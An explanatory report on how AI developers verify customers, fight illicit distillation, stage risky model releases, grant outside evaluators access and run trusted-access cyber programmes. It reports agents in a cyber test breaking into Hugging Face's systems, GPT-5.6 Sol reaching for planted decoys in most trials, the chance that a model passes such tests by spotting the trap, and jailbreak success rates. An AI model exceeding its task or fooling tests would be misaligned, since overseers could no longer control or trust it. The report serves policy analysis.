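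Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. It accepts similar documents to OpenAI but checks far fewer people. In June, a spokesman said the requirement applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Signs that someone is reselling Claude, or using it from China, Russia or Iran, can trigger a check. Anthropic bans the account if the user doesn't complete it.

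OpenAI's approach can stop abusers before they do anything suspicious, but it requires many honest customers to show ID. Anthropic's approach spares most honest customers that check, but it depends on Anthropic noticing the abuser first. Google's Gemini chatbot did not require a comparable ID check in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). Google's published conditions for higher Gemini API usage tiers cover billing, spending and waiting time, not identity documents.

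### Owners and purposes

A Chinese company could get around a rule based on location by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions.

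Indirect ownership can be hard to judge. If a Chinese company held 70% of a Luxembourg holding company that held 60% of the Viennese insurer, the Chinese company's indirect stake in the insurer would be 42%, but it would still control the insurer through the holding company. Anthropic gives the 50% test only as an example of control, so the insurer would probably lose access.

Anthropic defended its ban on China-controlled firms by arguing that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also wanted to prevent these firms from copying its models and competing with American companies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

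Company registers can reveal owners, but a buyer may hide behind a company with no visible connection to it. Anthropic believes that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, did this by setting up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Asking about purpose can expose a customer whose plans are clearly prohibited or whose business doesn't fit its request. OpenAI may ask for an organisation's activities or intended use during business verification, and providers ask much more of security researchers who want fewer safeguards. But a harmful business can give a nearly truthful answer. Anthropic found a Chinese studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised their members as human. At least 25,000 people talked to these invented members in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion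 app, and the deception was not visible in any single conversation.

### When the customer is a reseller

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own cloud services. The cloud company deals with the buyer, so Anthropic may not know who the end user is. The same problem arises when a software firm builds a product on an API, or when a routing service passes its customers' requests to several developers' models, because verifying the firm or the service does not identify the people who use it.

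Some resellers exist to hide their customers. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated users. One of those users had Claude draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Another proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' ordinary requests with attempts to copy Claude. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so a ban in one place doesn't shut them down.

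Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with cloud providers and other AI companies. Resellers could also attach a stable, anonymous code to each customer's requests. Developers could then link suspicious requests without learning the customer's name, though a customer who used several resellers would have several codes.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest reported networks of false accounts have been used for distillation, in which a developer sends a large set of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit distillation when a company does this with another company's model covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry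 practice begins.

A distiller also wants the teacher's reasoning, because a student model can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone. This is why Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning. According to Anthropic, operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. They then turned the results into training data for Qwen.

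In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The table shows the five for which it gave totals.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
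| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not published |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Caps on each account do little to stop a customer who opens many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account one million tokens a day, and a rival wants ten billion tokens of answers. One account would need 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, to collect them, but 10,000 accounts could do it in one day without any account exceeding its limit.

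Moonshot's accounts sent almost 300,000 requests during the ten-day operation. That is fewer than six per account per day, which seems far below any practical limit. A provider that asked only heavy users for ID would have missed these accounts. Alibaba's accounts were busier, averaging about 860 exchanges each on the peak day, still less than one a minute.

Individual requests may also look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Any business might send this, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for shared infrastructure and timing and tries to trace whole networks to one organisation. But when it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

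Outsiders cannot check these figures, which come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, partly by matching IP addresses and details attached to requests. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's questions. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called similar accusations from the White House "pure slander". In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies as distillers of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

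OpenAI and Google have reported distillation attempts too. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to testimony by Mahmood.

The number of exchanges also does not show how much the rival models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Moonshot also used some of the traffic to serve its own customers, passing off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model, and it saved at least some of those answers for training.

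Distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy does not come with the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about such tasks. It is unclear how large this effect was in the Chinese models.

### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

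Customers who pass an identity check give up some privacy. Anthropic may collect an ID scan, a selfie and a template of the person's facial geometry. It uses an outside company, Persona, whose investors include the fund of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. Palantir supplies surveillance technology to US immigration authorities. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* recounted that researchers found some of Persona's code exposed on government-authorised servers earlier in 2026. Persona fixed the problem and denied working with federal agencies, but the messaging service Discord dropped its plan to use the company for age checks after users protested.

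Anthropic replies that it does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, and that Persona must encrypt the data and delete it on schedule. These protections are useful, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives no deletion date. It also says the data will be used only to confirm who someone is, yet it lets Persona use the data to improve fraud prevention.

Some legitimate customers have no acceptable document. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asked whether Russian IDs qualified, and another user replied that the only advice they could find was to try one. OpenAI now accepts residence permits, which might help a Russian engineer living in Vienna. But it also requires an ID from "your country's government", so it is unclear whether an Austrian permit would qualify.

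Mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI rejected a screen capture of an ID from a developer called ryanlldridge, who then found that the organisation could not try again. In another thread, *Unable to reset the verification link*, a developer had been unable to use o3 through a work account for over a month and was paying for it through a personal one. Forum complaints cannot show how common such problems are. OpenAI says that no one can manually override a result, but that some customers may be able to retry or appeal, and that those it turns down keep their existing access. It would be fairer to give customers a right to have a person review the decision, especially when a business depends on the model.

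Determined abusers can use stolen documents or pay people to verify accounts for them. Identity checks make this more expensive if every account needs a different person. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, one ID could verify about four organisations a year, but now a rival that wanted 10,000 verified accounts would need 10,000 people. Paying each of them $50 would cost $500,000. A large company could afford that, but recruiting so many people would be slow and hard to hide.

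Anthropic's checks probably add less to a distiller's costs, because they come after Anthropic has flagged an account, and the distiller can abandon that account and open another. Asking everyone for ID before they could use a top model would close this gap, but it would mean collecting documents from many harmless users. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that stopping the false accounts completely would be very hard but that slowing them down was worth the effort.

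## How does a developer decide who gets a new model first?

Developers usually start with their own employees, then add outside testers and selected customers, and finally open the model to anyone who pays. Identity checks can confirm who the customers are, but not which of them should get the model first. Developers test for dangerous abilities to determine how much protection the model needs during the rollout. Companies have a lot of discretion under their policies for acting on the test results, and outsiders rarely get enough access to check those results.

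### From employees to paying customers

Companies often merge or skip some stages in this table. The last column lists reasons a cautious developer would wait.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What should stop it going further |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do, and whether it stays within its instructions | A dangerous ability for which no safeguard is ready |
| Outside testers | What the company's own tests missed | A way around the safeguards that the company can't yet close |
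| Selected partners | How the model behaves in real work at a few known organisations | Serious failures, even among customers the company chose |
| Limited preview | How often the safeguards fail, or block ordinary work | More harm or more false alarms than staff can deal with |
| General availability | Which rare failures and new abuses appear at scale | The developer can now only restrict or withdraw the model |

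Each stage exposes rarer problems because more people are using the model. Suppose the model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests. A hundred testers who each send 50 requests a day would see that failure about once every 20 days, so a one-week trial would probably miss it. A million customers who each send ten requests a day would see it about 100 times a day. The provider could then withdraw the model from its API, but it couldn't take back the attack code or other harmful material that customers had already obtained.

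Giving selected partners a model first can also help protect them from attacks. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the page for Google's scheme for vetted cyber defenders, describes early access as a head start for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, which can find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get similar tools. But the best organisations to protect first may be a poor sample of later customers, since a hospital's security team, for example, won't discover much about how a model handles insurance claims.

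### How thresholds turn test results into decisions

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. Developers set these levels by working backwards from possible harms. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes this process for cyber risk. Developers start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and study past cases such as the NotPetya malware. They also consider what tools and skills an attack takes, and whether the attacker is a novice or an advanced hacking group. An earlier version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined a threshold as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of these ways if nobody had taken precautions.

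OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A High model removes obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a larger scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field in February 2026. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention.
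- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, since it could do damage while still inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. OpenAI reported that the group decided neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement.

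Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. People had to decide how much help, and with what kind of weapon, would cross that threshold, because test scores alone don't determine it.

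Tests are also better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that writes a working attack clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A developer that restricted a model only after tests had proved the danger would often act too late, so developers need a rule for uncertain cases.

### GPT-6 Astra

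In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also set up automatic monitors to read the model's written reasoning whenever Astra worked as an agent, including during training. Government agencies and selected safety organisations were to test the model.

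OpenAI was also cautious because, that summer, agents taking one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of those agents, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The company paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August.

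On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, while finding and using two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser, so that opening a file was enough to run commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

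These results are alarming, but they don't obviously meet the first condition as written, which requires attacks on *many* critical systems without human intervention. The published expert work covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary of the finding describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard than the condition sets. The company may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have relied on the second condition. Either way, choosing the higher level was sensible because it brought stricter safeguards. But the same flexibility would let a company in a hurry choose the lower level.

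To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. Against malicious users, it combined refusal training, classifiers and later investigation of accounts. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The classifiers should catch some of these requests, and repeated attempts might expose the account. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a success rate against all the layers together, which would matter most for a release decision.

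To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also planted decoys in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the decoys as a trap would have got the same score.

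### Who got Astra, and when

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow in the coming days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans were already getting it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also started with limited access on 3 September and updated its announcement the next day to call Astra generally available.

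The one-day preview was too short for OpenAI to learn much about how customers would use or misuse the model, or for defenders to fix many weaknesses. OpenAI seems to have based its decision to release on the previous four weeks of testing and used the preview mainly to check that the service worked.

OpenAI's more important restriction applied to what customers could do with Astra. At first, only a small group of alpha testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests, and it refused a still wider range from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. Restricting only the dangerous uses makes more sense than withholding Astra from people who want it for ordinary work such as spreadsheets.

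Monitoring can still disrupt ordinary customers' work. OpenAI warned that its monitors might flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour, even in tasks with no obvious connection to security, and especially when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users can sometimes review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If the insurance firm in Vienna left an agent to process claims overnight, its staff might find half of them untouched in the morning.

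Other limits had little to do with cyber risk. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, but could get it by paying more. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* described how subscribers' access also depended on price. OpenAI estimated that Plus users could send between 5 and 45 Astra messages from their own computers every five hours, and users on the $200 plan between 100 and 900. For large companies, OpenAI left Astra switched off until an administrator enabled it.

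By the time Engadget published its guide, developers could also use Astra through the API. OpenAI raised the API limits on its lowest paid tier that autumn.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, promised it would be "rolling out soon", but at first only approved organisations in the Fairwind programme could use it. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon, Deep-Reasoning AI Model For Code And Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that thousands of Google employees were already using the model, and that Google was taking part in a voluntary scheme that gives the US government early access to new models. Google said feedback from the first testers would help it refine its safety measures before wider release.

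| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First outside customers | 3 September, Daybreak Access | 30 September, Fairwind |
| Ordinary paying customers | From 4 September, by plan | API from 13 October |
| Days between the two | 1 | 13 |
| Kept for vetted defenders | Advanced cybersecurity work | A version without the standard cyber restrictions |

Google's initial release was the more restrictive of the two, because companies outside the programme couldn't use Argon at all. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google gave no date for a public release and said only that paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would be next. Google also barred Fairwind partners from reselling or sharing their access. If partners comply, this stops customers from avoiding identity checks by going through a reseller, as they can under other schemes.

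The restriction lasted only thirteen days. Google's record of API changes lists Argon as generally available from 13 October. That is enough time for a security team to find some flaws, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Google's claim that Argon had already found a critical one in software used by hospitals worldwide. Repairing such software in every hospital would probably take longer. The defenders' head start therefore depends mostly on how well the ordinary version's cyber restrictions hold up after release.

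### What the companies have promised

Daybreak, Fairwind and the rest are the companies' own choices, so it matters what their policies oblige them to do. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who work at or with the non-profit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each company on all of them.

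Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best rival on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard. On risk treatment, which covers safeguards, the median was 21% and the best available practice would have scored 54%.

The low scores reflect whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A careful company with a vague document would score badly. Scoring also takes judgement, and the ideal comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author helped write the study. The specific gaps are still informative, even for readers who doubt the percentages.

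The most relevant gap is that, according to Stelling and colleagues, companies may be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards are set at the right level. They want companies to set thresholds in pairs. The first is the test result that would show a model has become more dangerous, and the second is how well the safeguards must then work. To show that the second is strict enough, a company has to say how much risk it will accept, ideally as a probability of a given amount of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

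In a restricted release, OpenAI could show that only certain testers had Astra's advanced cyber features, but it could not show that this restriction was enough without first defining what would count as enough. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That judgement may be correct, but outsiders have no standard to check it against.

The policies also leave the companies room to change course. Most say that a company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and several let the company judge risk relative to what competitors are doing. If one company lowers its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking any promise. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

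California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. This makes clear promises riskier than vague ones, so developers have more reason to be vague. Regulators could remove that incentive by specifying some of the framework's content themselves, starting with the evidence a company must have before it widens access.

### What outside evaluators need

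Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but an ordinary API account is poorly suited to this. The model's safeguards hide what it could do for someone who got past them, and rate limits can prevent an evaluator from running enough trials. An evaluator who has to wait for the public release also finds any danger too late to affect that release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

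With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the results. Black-box testing is more useful if the developer switches off its classifiers and provides a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether the model couldn't do a task or declined to. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives full access to them, including the weights.

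Access to a model's internals can make rare behavior easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, the evaluator could estimate how likely the answer is from a single request, if the answer is short.

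A developer's test results and details of its safeguards can help evaluators find what the developer overlooked. They also help evaluators interpret published scores, for instance by showing whether the developer tested the released model or a specially trained variant.

Evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and rerun those that went wrong. This reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, so developers can benefit too.

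Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, which they call AL1 to AL3:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

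The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Astra seems to qualify for AL3 because it is the first model at a new level of danger. In its announcements of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not specify what access its outside testers would get or for how long.

### The developers' security objections

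Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators early access. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. An evaluator with a version that never refuses requests could use it to commit a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes time from staff who may have little experience of it.

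Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make these objections specific enough to answer. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and developers. It sets six types of access, from simple queries to the computers that run the model, against seven security risks:

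- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The report rates the severity of each combination and proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls for each kind of risk. A developer can use this matrix to refuse or limit one type of access without refusing them all. For example, a developer that mainly fears theft of its weights can still share test results and run an evaluator's experiments on its own machines. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of actual incidents, and Google paid for the project. Still, this approach is better than judging all access together as either safe or dangerous.

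The access levels do not yet have settled definitions. Hurel and colleagues adopt the AL1 to AL3 scale but place fine-tuning (further training of the model on the evaluator's own data) in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree to AL2 access but have different expectations about whether it includes fine-tuning. A contract would be clearer if it listed the permitted operations.

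For many of the risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries use with auditors: accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and secure rooms for reading sensitive documents. An API can also expose selected internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A full white-box evaluation is harder to protect, and some of the privacy technology proposed for it is still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

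The objection is weakest when evaluators ask for something that customers already have. OpenAI gave selected testers Astra's advanced cyber features, and Google gave defenders a version of Argon without the standard cyber restrictions. Both companies evidently thought that vetting and contracts made this safe enough, so they would need a special reason to deny a vetted evaluator the same version. Giving evaluators an extra three weeks with the same supervised account also adds little risk of theft. It may delay a launch, but that is mainly a commercial cost.

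## How do vetted users get a model with fewer safeguards?

The defenders who received less restricted versions of Astra and Argon had to join a trusted access programme, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has another for biology. The programmes' rules have changed every few months, but both companies now give many security professionals models with moderately relaxed safeguards and keep the most permissive models for a smaller group.

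### What a request can't reveal

A defender and an attacker may type the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix them or exploit them. Because of this dual-use problem, a filter on the wording can't block the attacker without also blocking the defender. Asking users to confirm that their work is authorised doesn't help much, because an attacker can lie. The provider therefore needs information from outside the conversation.

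Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers apply for a model with fewer safeguards, and vetting admits 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. The provider then serves 8,000 defenders and 5 attackers. The table compares this with other kinds of vetting. All the numbers are invented.

| Share admitted (defenders, attackers) | Defenders served | Defenders turned away | Attackers served | Defenders served per attacker |
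|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% (no vetting) | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 95%, 50% | 9,500 | 500 | 50 | 190 |
| 80%, 5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 20%, 1% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Loosening vetting from the third row to the second admits 1,500 more defenders and 45 more attackers. That is about 33 defenders for each extra attacker, much worse than the average of 190. Tightening it from the third row to the fourth keeps out four more attackers but turns away another 6,000 defenders. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more damage an attacker could do with the model than without it. It would be a poor trade if attackers could get similar help from a model anyone can download, but perhaps a good one if the model could help them shut down a power grid.

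The 5% figure also assumes that each attacker applies once. If every attacker could apply ten times under different names, with an independent 5% chance each time, about 40 of the 100 would get in (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Requiring identity documents makes repeated applications harder, so it is useful even if the documents provide no information about a person's intentions.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was adding classifiers to detect suspicious cyber activity and expected them to interrupt some legitimate security work. Verified users would face fewer interruptions, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

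That spring, OpenAI added levels to the programme. The highest level gave users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer requests. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The new model could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, as VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported. Reverse-engineering lets an analyst work out what malware does without its source code.

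In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three access levels: the ordinary model, the same model with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with two requests. The first was for working attack code for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A security team might use such code to check that a repair works. The ordinary model refused and offered a harmless version scanner instead, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it on the practice server.

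OpenAI said that trusted access would still not permit credential theft, malware deployment, hiding from detection, keeping a foothold in a hacked machine, or attacks on other people's systems. But nothing in the second request shows who owns the website, so the model can't easily tell if the user is lying about having permission. At the highest access level, the ban on attacking other people's systems therefore depends heavily on vetting and monitoring.

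OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August under the name Daybreak, with a Blue level for most defenders and a Red level for specialists. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screened cyber requests from ordinary customers. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training.

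The two levels differ greatly on dangerous requests. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced tasks, such as getting around a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time and Sol under Blue 2.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these tasks because Sol itself had learned to refuse them. Blue is more useful for requests that the model would answer but a classifier would block, including many in malware analysis and incident response.

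One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Sol refused it with and without Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Testers hired to imitate criminals need programs like this, but criminals also use them to steal logins. Using the program against a stranger would break OpenAI's rules, but a Red user would already have it from the model.

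GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that selected Red customers got it first, the rest would get it over the coming weeks, and all Red customers could now use GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, but GPT-6 Cyber is also more capable. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 Linux kernel flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system.

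The table shows the levels in November 2026, as OpenAI describes them in its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak.

| Level | Models with reduced refusals | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | None | General use |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra | Developing attack code, penetration testing, imitating an attacker |
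| Daybreak Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | The same work with OpenAI's most capable cyber model |

Blue users can choose Astra, but they get it with the standard safeguards. In September, OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders its advanced cyber abilities through Blue, but in November it was still working on this. The delay explains the results of a remote-attack test that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Cyber, in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra under Blue refused all of them. The results show how much the models' safeguards differ, but they are almost no evidence of which model is better at these attacks.

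### Keeping an account in the right hands

Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme verify their identity through Persona, a company that Anthropic also uses. They present a government ID and undergo know-your-customer checks, and OpenAI considers other signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations apply separately. OpenAI rejects anyone whose check shows they are under 18, and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

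Vetted accounts are an obvious target for theft. In the invented example, if thieves took over 0.1% of the 8,000 defenders' accounts in a year, eight attackers would gain access through stolen accounts, compared with five who got through vetting. Because of this risk, OpenAI began requiring individual members to use a hardware security key on 1 September and gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

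The key is a small device that holds a secret code for signing in. The code never leaves the device, so a thief can't copy it or trick the owner into typing it on a fake website. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager instead. Members also need a second secure way to sign in, and anyone who loses access to all their sign-in methods must use a recovery key and wait 48 hours. Under the terms OpenAI published in May, organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

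The extra security protects better than another identity check would, because it applies every time the person signs in. It doesn't protect against a member who misuses the account or hands over the device. It also burdens honest users, because members who switch it off lose their access and must verify their identity again, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI also limits which of an organisation's requests get reduced safeguards. An owner of the organisation has to switch on Daybreak for a particular API project, and each request must specify the right level. If a request doesn't, the ordinary safeguards apply. A company can therefore give its security team a permissive model without also using it in a customer-service chatbot that strangers can manipulate.

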